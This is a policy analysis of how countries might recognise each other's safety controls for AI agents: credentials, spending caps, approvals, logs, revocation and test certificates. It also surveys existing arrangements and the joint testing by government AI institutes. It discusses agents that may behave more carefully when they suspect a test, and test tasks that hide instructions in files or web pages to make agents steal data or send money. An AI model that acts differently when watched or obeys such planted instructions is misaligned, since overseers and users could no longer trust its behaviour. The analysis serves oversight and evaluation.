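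The weak point in Saluste's argument is the word "authorization". She cites a WTO text on services that describes authorisation as the result of a procedure in which an applicant shows that it complies. An Argentinian company that receives European data has not applied for anything. Saluste answers that the talks between Argentina's government and the Commission are the procedure, and that the word's ordinary meaning is broad enough to cover the outcome. Her answer is plausible, but no WTO ruling has interpreted the phrase in Article VII.

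If she is right, the EU would have to explain why it has not notified the WTO of any adequacy decision. It would also have to answer India's complaint there that the Commission cannot say exactly what standard a country has to meet. The Commission considers trade and political ties when it chooses which countries to assess, and it would have to show that these criteria don't unfairly exclude others.

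Gregory Shaffer, a trade law scholar, had much earlier described Safe Harbor, the first EU-US data arrangement, as a mutual recognition agreement. Saluste notes that he did not test it against the requirements of Article VII. His description fits in that American companies promised to follow principles negotiated with the EU and an American agency enforced those promises, much as an American laboratory tests a product against European rules. It fits less well because the companies could certify themselves without an accredited body checking them first, and because the United States did not recognise European privacy law in return. European companies did not need that recognition, since the United States had no general restriction on sending personal data abroad.

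Two countries that approve each other usually do so separately, each under its own law. Saluste counts 11 of the 15 EU approvals as potentially mutual, because those countries or territories also treat the EU as adequate. The other four, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States, had not made a matching decision when she wrote. Colombia recognises the EU and every country the EU has approved, although the EU has not approved Colombia.

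The arrangement between the EU and Japan comes closest to real mutuality. The two announced their decisions together, and the Commission called the result a "mutual adequacy arrangement". But Japan added rules to satisfy the EU, which changed none of its own. The two decisions are also legally separate, so if the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European one, data could stop flowing freely to Japan while Japanese companies kept sending data to Europe under Japan's decision.

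Under the 1998 product agreement, if one side broke its promises on electrical safety and the other lost market access as a result, the injured side could suspend its own obligations, as the EU did. An adequacy decision, by contrast, is supposed to depend on how well the foreign country protects data, whether or not that country recognises the EU in return. This is a sensible rule for a fundamental right, but it means a country gains no legal advantage by offering recognition of its own.

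### How many agreements would it take?

The form of recognition also affects how much work governments would have to do to cover many countries. Suppose *n* countries each want their assessments to count in all the others.

If *n* countries use one-way decisions, each has to judge the *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) decisions. A bilateral agreement covers both directions, so they need half as many, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If they all join a single scheme, they need *n* accessions. For 20 countries, that means 380 decisions, 190 agreements or 20 accessions. A 21st country would add 40 decisions, 20 agreements or one accession.

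Bilateral agreements do not normally form a network by themselves. Under Article 19 of the 1998 agreement, neither side has to accept results from a third country just because the other side does. If the EU accepted tests from Japanese laboratories, the United States would still need its own agreement with Japan.

The count treats every decision, agreement and accession as equal, but they are not. The medicines agreement counts as one, but the FDA had to assess 28 inspectorates to put it fully into effect. Agreements may also need a separate annex for each sector, and 190 agreements with six annexes each would have 1,140 in total. On the other hand, countries that trade little with each other may not need an agreement, and a country can copy someone else's list, as Colombia did.

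The count also leaves out the work of agreeing on a single scheme, which needs a standard that all 20 countries can accept. The easiest way to get agreement may be to require less. The Common Criteria members kept their scheme broad by lowering the level that everyone had to accept.

A country can join a scheme without giving the scheme's certificates any legal effect. The Global CBPR Forum has ten members, so full recognition would mean each accepting certificates from the other nine, or 90 one-way acceptances. The Forum's annual report names only three members that treat the privacy certificate as a legal basis for transfers. Those three could account for at most 27 of the 90.

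## Which safety controls could travel with an agent?

Identity credentials, spending limits and activity logs are the best candidates for portable controls, which a second country accepts without repeating the whole assessment. They leave evidence that a foreign authority can check for itself, such as a digital signature or a blocked payment. Human approval is harder to accept from abroad because it depends on how carefully a manager reads each request. Test results are the hardest because they depend on how the agent's AI model behaves, and a small change to the agent can make them out of date.

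A common technical format helps with all of these because it lets the host country read the evidence. The host country's law still determines how much weight that evidence carries.

### Identity and proof of who authorised the agent

When the purchasing agent from the earlier example emails an order to a supplier in Japan, the supplier needs to know whether that agent sent it, which company the agent acts for, and whether the company authorised the order.

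Digital signatures can show where a message came from. The agent holds a secret number, called a private key, and anyone may have the matching public key. The agent signs each message with the private key, and the supplier's software checks the signature with the public key. If the check succeeds, someone holding the private key signed the message and nobody has changed it since.

The signature doesn't show who holds the key. To find out, the supplier needs a credential from an issuer it trusts, stating that the public key belongs to an agent of the German manufacturer. It also needs a statement, signed by the manufacturer, that authorises the agent to buy parts up to a certain value until a certain date. The signature, credential and statement can all use standard formats that software in any country can read.

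Before relying on these documents, a Japanese authority would have to know three things that software can't find out from the file: how the issuer checks companies' identities, how quickly it cancels a stolen credential, and whether the person who signed the authorisation had the power to commit the manufacturer.

Many agents don't yet have their own credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, describes people giving agents their personal passwords, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. The post also warns about bearer tokens, digital passes that work for whoever holds them. A safer token works only if the agent can also prove that it holds a particular private key.

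#### NIST's concept paper

NIST wants to show companies how to solve these problems with existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists candidates including OAuth, which gives software limited access to an account without the owner's password, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The paper proposes linking each agent to a specific user and each action to a specific agent.

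The project is at an early stage. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of them. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. The page uses "SI" (for superintelligence) where the paper had "AI". The planned product is a practice guide with worked examples, so NIST would not vouch for any particular agent.

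The guide would also not cover the Japanese supplier's problem, at least at first. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside a company, where the company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. They exclude "external agents from untrusted sources" from the initial work, and for the supplier that includes a purchasing agent from an unfamiliar German company.

#### Estonia's agent code

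Estonia's government wants an official register that shows which agent acts for whom. On 17 June 2026 the prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal for "AI ID codes" for agents acting on behalf of people, companies or organisations. According to the government's press release, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), users could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or drawing up a payment, or set it a financial limit. They would no longer have to give it access to everything they can access themselves.

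In the personal essay *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) calls the plan much more modest than the legal rights for AI described in some press coverage. It would extend Estonia's existing system for delegating authority to cover agents, without making them legal persons.

The plan has since narrowed. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that under the October draft only individuals could register at first, with one agent each. A shared register would let authorities check who is behind an agent. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own.

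Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to an Estonian ID card.

No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, but the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Public Information Act, so it would need parliament's approval to become law. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости.

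Ansper's objection would matter even more abroad. A code in a register shows that somebody registered an agent. Unless the agent can also sign, a Japanese supplier cannot tell whether the agent quoting the code is the one in the register. The German manufacturer, as a company, could not use the first version of the scheme anyway.

#### China's split-knowledge system

The Chinese system described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* makes an agent traceable without telling the businesses it deals with who owns it. It divides the knowledge of the owner between two government bodies:

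1. The owner proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. The ministry sends the State Information Center, a body under the economic planning commission, a reference number for the owner, but no name.
2. The State Information Center links that number to the agent's public key. It issues a credential confirming that the agent has a verified owner.
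3. When the agent contacts a service that requires proof, it generates a fresh one from the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps it as a record, but learns neither the name nor the reference number.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, and then order the ministry to match it to a name.

Neither body alone can identify the owner. The paper acknowledges that this protection is administrative, since both bodies belong to the same state and no technical barrier stops that state from ordering both to answer. The process for companies is similar but uses the business register instead of the ministry's service.

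The July 2026 paper describes the system as built and due for public launch in the third quarter of that year. It gives no results from real use. Registration is voluntary, although services can refuse agents that lack the credential.

| | What a foreign supplier could verify | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's project | Nothing from the project itself; a company that follows the standards could show signed credentials | Whether to trust the company that issued them |
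| Estonia's agent code | That a person has registered an agent, if foreigners can consult the register | Whether this is the registered agent, unless it can also sign |
| China's split-knowledge system | That the agent has a verified owner and made this particular request | The owner's name, and whether the owner authorised the purchase |

The Chinese credential may be enough for a supplier paid in advance, but one that ships first and invoices later needs the buyer's name, because it can't sue a buyer it knows only by a reference number. Tracing also becomes less exact if an agent creates helpers that share its key, since the record then leads to the whole group and not to the helper that acted.

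Even a perfect credential would leave legal questions open. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. If the employee who set up the purchasing agent had no power to commit the manufacturer to large orders, the manufacturer could dispute such an order even if every signature were genuine. A court would then have to decide which country's law on representation applies.

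### Permission and spending limits

An agent's credentials can carry limits on what it may do. Older access tokens describe permissions in broad terms, such as "payments". NIST points to a newer extension of OAuth, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows much more specific permissions. The manufacturer could use it to let the agent order ball bearings from one supplier, for no more than 5,000 euros, until Friday. Transaction Tokens, a specification in development, is meant to carry such limits when one agent passes work to another, so that authority narrows with each handover.

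The two countries would also have to agree on how to define the spending limit. If the limit is 5,000 euros, an order for 4,800 plus 500 for shipping exceeds it only if shipping counts. If the limit applies to each order rather than each day, an agent could place ten orders of 4,000 euros in a day and spend 40,000 without asking anyone. A shared format therefore needs separate fields for the currency, the period, and whether tax and shipping count.

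A spending limit is fairly easy to verify. If the cap is 10,000 euros, an assessor can submit an order for 10,001 and see whether the payment system blocks it. A Japanese authority could repeat that check in minutes, or accept an American laboratory's report of the result.

It is harder to show that the agent has no other way to pay. The assessor needs a full list of the accounts and credentials the agent can use, and that list depends on how the manufacturer runs its systems. A finding about the provider's product doesn't cover this, so Japan would need evidence from the manufacturer as well.

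Booth and colleagues also point out that it is hard to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what that will be. If the agent's task includes finding a supplier, the manufacturer can't name that supplier in advance. It could allow a category of suppliers instead, but then somebody has to decide which companies belong to that category.

Local law still sets the size of the limit. Japan could accept an American finding that the cap works but set a lower cap, as under most mutual recognition agreements.

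### Human approval

A digital approval can be very precise. The purchasing manager signs a record of the supplier, goods, price and expiry time. If the price changes, the signature no longer matches the order and the agent has to ask again.

The host authority would need to verify that only the manager can produce this signature. An agent running under the manager's user account might be able to approve its own orders. NIST warns that giving agents a user's account lets them impersonate the user.

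A genuine signature also doesn't show that the manager read the order. According to NIST, people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" automatically to keep the work moving. Singapore's framework suggests tracking how often reviewers reject proposals and how quickly they respond, but those figures apply only to one company's staff. Japan could accept a foreign finding that the provider's approval screen displays orders correctly, but could not infer from it that managers at every company using the product pay attention to the screen.

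NIST mentions that letting a person approve a "flight plan" of actions in advance can reduce the number of requests. The manager might approve a plan to collect three quotes and buy the cheapest. But if another country requires approval of each purchase, it may not accept approval given before anyone knew the price.

Local law also determines who may approve. A country could require approval from an employee of the deployer, someone with a particular qualification or, as the EU will for some biometric matches, two people. A common format is still possible, but it has to record every approver's identity and role so that each country can apply its own rule.

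### Activity logs

A useful log entry records the time, the agent, the tool it used, the action, the result and the authorisation for it. Booth and colleagues also propose tracking where the agent's instructions and data came from, which helps investigators work out why the agent acted as it did.

Each log entry can include a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it, which makes tampering visible. If somebody alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. An authority in any country can run this check, but it needs a trustworthy copy of the latest fingerprint to detect whether somebody has rewritten the whole chain.

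The fingerprints don't show that the log is complete, because an action that never entered the log leaves no gap in the chain. The best check is a second record that somebody else keeps. Under the Chinese system, the service an agent contacts keeps its own proof of each request. If the Japanese supplier did the same, an investigator could compare the supplier's list of orders with the manufacturer's log. Neither record would cover effects outside the system, such as a delivery to the wrong factory.

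Logs also vary in detail. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a scale that runs from no attribution, through one record per session and one per request, to a signature on every message. More detail makes actions easier to attribute, but it also makes it easier for a service to track an agent's activity over time. If Japan required a record of each request, it could not accept an American finding about a log with only one record per session, however well the log was protected.

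Local law governs how long companies keep logs, which personal details the logs may contain and who may demand to see them. A host authority that accepts a foreign finding about a log does not gain the right to read it. Access is a separate problem when the log is stored abroad.

### Stopping and revocation

Stopping an agent interrupts what it is doing. Revocation withdraws its credentials, so other systems refuse to deal with it. The manufacturer needs both controls, because an agent that has lost its credentials may keep running, and a copy of a stopped agent may still hold valid credentials.

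Revocation is easier to put into a common format. An issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, or issue credentials that expire quickly and decline to renew them. In the Chinese system, services that require proof check it at every request, so a cancellation takes effect at the next request. A service that doesn't ask for proof might keep dealing with the agent.

If services check only a credential's expiry date, the possible damage after a revocation depends on how long the credential has left. An agent that places *r* orders a minute, each worth at most *L* euros, with a credential that lasts *T* minutes could spend up to *T* × *r* × *L* after revocation. At one order a minute and 5,000 euros an order, that is up to 75,000 euros for a 15-minute credential and 2.4 million for an eight-hour one. A host authority could use this formula to set a maximum lifetime without knowing anything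 about the agent's AI model.

It would still need to test the stop function. The test should check how long the agent takes to stop, whether its helpers stop too, and what happens to unfinished work. Stopping the purchasing agent after it orders but before it pays could leave the manufacturer with a contract and no record that it owes money.

A Japanese authority may have no legal power to make a German company switch off its agent. It may have more power over Japanese suppliers and banks, which could refuse the agent's credentials if they check a revocation list. Revocation is therefore more useful to a host country than a stop button in Germany, if local law lets the authority add a foreign agent to the list. Neither measure cancels an order that a supplier has already accepted.

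### Test results

A test result describes one version of an agent, with particular instructions, tools and permissions, in a particular setting. A laboratory can record these details in a signed report. A host authority can verify the signature, but it must also confirm that the agent now in use is the one the laboratory tested. That is difficult when the model runs on the provider's servers, because the authority may have to rely on the provider to say which version is running.

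Common Criteria certificates are also tied to one version and configuration, but this rule is harder to apply to agents. Booth and colleagues describe how the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, lets an agent discover tools while it works. Its tools can therefore change without anyone releasing a new version. A certificate would have to come with a closed list of tools or a rule about which ones the agent may add.

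If every change to an agent ended its certificate, the certificate might be invalid within a week, but if no change did, it would soon describe an agent that no longer exists. A reasonable compromise would be to decide which changes end a certificate based on what the test measured. The table applies this to two tests of the purchasing agent: whether the payment system blocks orders above the cap, and whether the agent itself asks a person when an order looks unusual.

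| Change | Payment system blocks large orders | Agent asks about unusual orders |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model | Still valid if the blocking software is separate and unchanged | No longer valid |
| New payment tool | Not valid for that tool until somebody tests it | Repeat the test with the tool |
| Higher spending cap | Repeat one quick check at the new value | Repeat the test with larger orders |
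| Orders in a new language | Still valid | Repeat the test in that language |
| Reworded instructions | Still valid | Repeat a sample of the test |
| New purchasing manager | Still valid | Still valid, but check the manager's approvals separately |

The second test has a further weakness, even if nothing changes. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides the oversight of AI into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A certificate based on tests is a form of auditing, and it is reliable only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests.

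That assumption fails if the agent suspects it is being tested and behaves more carefully as a result. Good results from an agent that often suspects a test are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, even if nobody can show that the suspicion changes its behaviour.

An invented example shows how much weaker the evidence could be. Suppose a laboratory tests the purchasing agent with 300 unusual orders, and it asks for approval every time. If the agent treats real orders in the same way, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it fails to ask in less than about 1% of such cases (1 − 0.05^(1/300)). Now suppose that in 96% of the trials the agent considered that it might be in a test. A sceptical Japanese authority might count only the other 12 trials, which would let it be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 22%.

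The 22% does not estimate how often the agent would fail. The suspicion may have had no effect, in which case the authority is discarding good evidence. But the agent may also have suspected a test in some of the 12 trials without showing it. The 96% is an assumption, and the figure for a real purchasing agent could be much lower.

A certificate should report how often the model considered that it might be in a test, and the host country should put less weight on behavioural results when the figure is high. The country could accept those results for a short period and compare them with logs from real use. Tests of controls outside the model are much less affected by whether the model suspects a test. For example, a payment system that blocks every order above 10,000 euros will do so whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

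### An order for 7,200 euros

The limits in this example are invented. Suppose a US authority has assessed the purchasing agent, which makes the United States the home country, and allows it to place orders of up to 10,000 euros without human approval. Japan, the host country, allows only 5,000. The German manufacturer has set its own cap at 10,000, and German law adds no limit. Japan has agreed to accept US findings about the agent's credentials, spending cap and log, but not about the approval step.

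The agent finds suitable ball bearings at a Japanese supplier for 7,200 euros. The highest value it may order alone is the lowest of the three limits:

min(10,000, 10,000, 5,000) = 5,000 euros

The order is 2,200 euros over the Japanese limit, so it has to be stopped. The best place to stop it is the manufacturer's own system, before the agent sends anything, because the supplier might be able to treat the message as a binding offer. That system needs to have the Japanese limit and a record that the supplier is in Japan. If it has only the American limit, it will let the order through, and the supplier's ordering system becomes the next safeguard.

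That system would confirm that the signature is genuine and that the credential identifies the manufacturer, hasn't been revoked and authorises orders of up to 10,000 euros. But the order contains no human approval, so the system would reject it and return the reason in a standard format. If the supplier doesn't check either, the bank might still block the payment, though by then the two companies may already have a contract.

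The manufacturer's purchasing manager can approve the order if Japanese law accepts an approver abroad. No AI agent can approve it. The American provider can't either, because it has no authority to spend the manufacturer's money. The supplier's salesperson is human but can't approve the order because they work for the other side.

The manager sees the goods, the price, the delivery terms and the Japanese rule that caused the request, and signs an approval for this order only. The agent then resends the order with the approval attached. If the supplier has since raised the price to 7,600 euros, the approval no longer matches the order and the manager has to decide again.

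The manufacturer's log now shows the first attempt, the reason it stopped, the manager's decision and the final order. The supplier has its own record of what it received. Japan accepts the American finding that nobody can alter the manufacturer's log without leaving a trace, so its authority doesn't need to examine the logging software. It still checks the approval step, including whether the screen shows the manager an accurate translation of the supplier's Japanese terms. The American laboratory had tested that step only in English, with orders above 10,000 euros.

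An order for 4,000 euros would have gone through without approval, but one for 12,000 would need it under both countries' rules. The manager's signature could satisfy both if each country accepts the same approver. If Japan insisted on an approver in Japan, the manufacturer would have to appoint someone there, and an order the agent prepared in the afternoon in Germany would probably wait until the next morning in Tokyo.

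## What recognition already exists for AI safety rules and tests?

Three US states let AI developers meet some state duties by following US federal safety standards, but no other outside standards. The EU AI Act lets foreign bodies assess AI systems under European rules if their country has an agreement with the EU, though no such agreement appears to exist for AI yet. The other arrangements are voluntary and have little or no legal effect. They include a certificate for companies that manage AI well, comparisons of national frameworks, company reports and joint tests by government institutes.

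The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each of them.

| Arrangement | What is compared? | Who judges? | Who enforces? | What happens after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's equivalence clause | Federal and state reporting rules | A state agency | The state attorney general | The agency must withdraw its approval if the federal rule no longer qualifies |
| Article 39 of the EU AI Act | Foreign assessment bodies and European requirements for such bodies | Authorities, under an agreement with the EU | European authorities | A substantially modified AI system needs a new assessment |
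| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's management of AI and an international standard | A private certifier | The certifier, by withdrawing the certificate | The certifier looks at it in its regular audits |
| Mappings between frameworks | The texts of two frameworks | The agencies behind them | Nobody | The agencies have to update the mapping |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies' accounts of their own practices | The reader | Nobody | The company can update its report |
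| Joint government tests | The behaviour of AI models on set tasks | Government institutes | Nobody | The institutes have to test again |

### American states and federal standards

California's law on the largest AI models, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules for reporting critical safety incidents. The state rules give developers 15 days to report an incident to the office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. If a developer declares to the office that it will use the federal alternative, California treats it as complying with the state rules as far as it meets the federal ones.

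The federal document must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Its reporting requirements must also be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, a phrase the law does not define. The office decides whether a federal document qualifies. A federal rule that covered the same incidents with a 20-day deadline might qualify, but one that covered only cyberattacks probably would not. The EU's "essentially equivalent" test for data protection was similarly open to dispute.

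California has already decided that the federal rule doesn't have to require any reports to go to California, so the state could accept an arrangement under which it learns of fewer incidents than it does now.

The clause can also make voluntary advice binding. A federal guidance document may impose no duties by itself, but a developer that chooses to rely on it breaks California law by failing to follow it. A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The office can choose whether to designate a federal document, but it must revoke the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions. The law sets no timetable for checking whether designated documents still meet them.

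Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a law firm alert, compares this clause with those of New York and Illinois. Like this clause, New York's covers only incident reporting. Illinois would also accept equivalent federal rules on two more duties, the safety framework developers must follow and independent audits. A federal audit could therefore replace a state one, which comes much closer to accepting another authority's assessment of an AI developer.

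The three states wrote these clauses mostly for future federal rules, since Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses may also protect the state laws. If a developer can comply with both state and federal law by following the federal rule, a court has less reason to find that federal law has displaced the state's.

These clauses would not help the American provider of the purchasing agent in Japan, or a Japanese provider in California, because they accept only federal standards. California could not use them to designate a Japanese or European rule, however strict. They also concern much more serious events than bad purchases. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But a country could easily adapt the wording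 by replacing "federal" with "foreign" and keeping the rest, including the duty to withdraw recognition when the other side's rule changes.

### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows the EU to accept foreign tests, but not foreign rules. Organisations called notified bodies check some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A body in a country that has an agreement with the EU can do the same work if it meets the Act's requirements for independence and competence, or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

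The agreement has to come first, and the EU does not appear to have concluded one that covers the AI Act. The 1998 agreement with the United States does not cover AI, so an American laboratory cannot use Article 39 today, even if it is as good as any in Europe.

An agreement would also have a limited effect on agents, because the Act lets the providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III assess their own systems. The provider of a recruitment agent would normally need no outside assessor, foreign or European. Article 39 would matter more for some biometric systems, and for AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. The purchasing agent isn't high-risk, so there would be no assessment for an American body to take over.

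### Standards, mappings and company reports

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires measures such as clear responsibilities, risk assessments and regular internal reviews. A company can pay a certifier to audit it against the standard, and accreditation gives foreign customers some reason to trust the certifier. But the certificate covers the company's procedures, so the German manufacturer could hold one and still run a purchasing agent whose spending cap doesn't work.

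An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has little legal effect. In the EU, only European standards that the Commission has formally listed give a provider a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't do so by itself. Colorado's 2024 AI law went further. As originally passed, it gave companies a possible defence if they found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's risk framework. Faveri and colleagues reported in 2025 that a task force was working on changes to the law. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but lets them choose which ones.

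Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and note that companies don't know which ones to follow or whom to hire to check that they comply. An international standard makes recognition easier only if both countries rely on the same one.

Some governments have instead compared their frameworks line by line. Policy Network on AI's *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a draft discussion paper, describes a joint mapping between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's risk management framework. The draft says the two countries achieved interoperability this way, which is true in the limited sense that a company that has done the work for one framework can see which parts of the other it has covered. But both frameworks are voluntary, so the mapping satisfies no legal duty, and neither government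 promised to accept the other's test results. As with CIPL's comparison of privacy rules, overlap between two texts doesn't show that a company complies with either.

Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, run by the OECD, companies that develop advanced AI fill in a common questionnaire about how they apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct, including how they find risks, test models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. The main benefit is that regulators in different countries can read the same account, but they still have to check whether it is true because the companies describe themselves. The framework creates no legal duty, and no country appears to accept a report in place of its own requirements.

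California requires developers to publish certain information about each new model, but lets them include it in a larger document they already produce, such as a system card (a developer's public description of a model and its tests). A government could similarly accept a Hiroshima report as a way to provide information it already requires, without accepting anyone else's judgement about safety.

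### Joint tests of agents

Government AI institutes have tested agents together, which is the closest thing so far to a shared assessment. They belong to a network founded in November 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has refocused on the science of evaluation, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

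The International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested a foundation model in its pilot as a "proof-of-concept" (*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*). It moved on to agents in its third exercise, in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant, although part of the exercise used software from the American institute.

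Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents, each built on a different AI model, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. A third group left out a detail the agent needed, such as which of several people with the same name should receive a message. The agents' tools only simulated actions such as sending money.

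The better agent handled between 33% and 57% of the tasks safely, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. These models are old, and the institutes cared more about the method than the scores. With 156 tasks, each run once, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points from sampling alone. UK AISI also notes that the dataset is small and calls the findings indicative.

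#### Would two institutes get the same result?

This can't be answered directly from the exercise, because Singapore ran the main tests for every language and the institutes then scored the records, mostly in their own languages. But the scoring alone caused plenty of disagreement. Reviewers of the same record sometimes differed on whether the agent had done harm, and some marked unclear cases as impossible to score while others chose pass or fail. They also had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

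Canada's institute reports a 57.1% pass rate for the agent in English, while France's reports 60% for the same agent, possibly because they treated unscorable tasks differently. For example, 89 passes would be 57.1% of all 156 tasks, but 60% of the 148 left after removing eight unscorable ones. A host country that required a 60% pass rate could accept or reject the agent depending on which method the foreign institute used.

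Two other AI models also judged every record, but this didn't solve the problem. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the reviewers, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

Translation also made the results harder to interpret. When a harmless request in Farsi contained a hidden malicious instruction, both agents passed more often than in English. Canada's reviewers concluded that the agents were probably just worse at carrying out the malicious instruction in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A good score in one language can therefore mean that the agent is either careful or incompetent, and a regulator needs the full records to tell which. The tasks also differed between languages. For the Hindi version, the Singaporean team replaced the Kenyan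 payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which is more familiar in India.

The second part of the exercise tested agents' hacking skills. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that its AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests, and Seah and colleagues name the UK and Australia as the other two. They used two sets of puzzles, one with 40 tasks and one with 79, and gave each agent ten attempts at each task. All three started from the same settings, then each changed different ones. The published results compare models and settings but not institutes, so they don't show how closely the three institutes' results matched.

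They do show how a laboratory's own test setup can change a score. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one agent's failures and 40% of the other's. Both agents failed all ten attempts at one task that needed a file from the internet. An ordinary web browser could open the file, but the test environment couldn't reach it. In another task, the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A laboratory that fixed these faults would probably report more capable agents than one that didn't.

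The best settings also differed between models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one model perform worse and barely affected the other. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend finding good settings for each model before the full test. This is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but it makes the score depend partly on how thoroughly the laboratory searched for settings. Their summary mistakenly swaps the two models, so a foreign regulator who read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both.

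These are problems of measurement, and trust between governments wouldn't solve them. If Japan wanted to accept an American test of the purchasing agent, it would need the tasks, the scoring rules, the settings and the records of failed attempts along with the score. The network has started to agree on such matters. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document published under the network's initials, starts with how to define an evaluation's aims and choose suitable tests. Governments can agree on methods more easily than they can agree to accept each other's results, but national interests affect the work on methods too. NIST (2026) says the American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, alongside high standards of measurement.

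### Monitoring and cross-border enforcement

In autumn 2026, Finland and Norway began leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, with support from the EU and opposition from the United States. The opposition matters because the body would need information from American companies, which build most of the leading models, and the US government could make that information easier or harder to get. Even with full American support, monitoring would amount to recognition only if countries also agreed to act on the body's findings.

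Few countries seem prepared for that kind of cooperation. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to August 2026. One of its 22 indicators combines recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. It asks whether each country has:

1. an accreditation body that has signed an international recognition arrangement
2. an agreement or joint statement with another country on regulating AI
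3. a way to handle cross-border complaints or disputes about AI
4. a record since 2024 of joint investigations, enforcement help or shared information on AI with other countries
5. court rulings or official decisions since 2024 on foreign AI providers
6. compliance reviews or market-access rules for AI services from abroad

The answers place the country in one of five tiers:

| Tier | What a country needs |
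|---|---|
| S | All six |
| A | Items 4 and 5, and either 3 or 6 |
| B | Item 4 or 5 |
| C | Item 3 or 6 |
| D | Does not qualify for a higher tier |

Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) reached S or A. About two-thirds did so for setting and updating AI standards, and more than half for taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods. The conference does not combine the indicators into national scores or rankings, and it warns that its researchers may have missed some countries' arrangements.

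The low figure is better evidence about enforcement than about recognition. A country can reach Tier A without recognising any foreign certificate if it investigates AI cases with other countries, rules on foreign providers and has a complaints or market-access system. A country with only the first two items (an accreditation body in an international arrangement and an agreement on AI regulation) would be in Tier D. The accreditation item isn't specific to AI, since accreditation bodies sign these arrangements for laboratories and certifiers of all kinds.

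The World Internet Conference recommends that countries first compare methods and run joint evaluations, and only gradually explore mutual recognition of test results. The 2025 exercise supports that order, because the institutes were still working out what should count as a pass.

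## What do the privacy precedents predict for AI agents?

Agreements on privacy and product safety support five predictions about how countries will treat each other's AI agents. The predictions concern supervisors, certificates, test reports, groups of countries and review dates. All five are inferences from how governments have treated personal data, life jackets and medicines, because no country appears to have accepted another's assessment of an agent yet.

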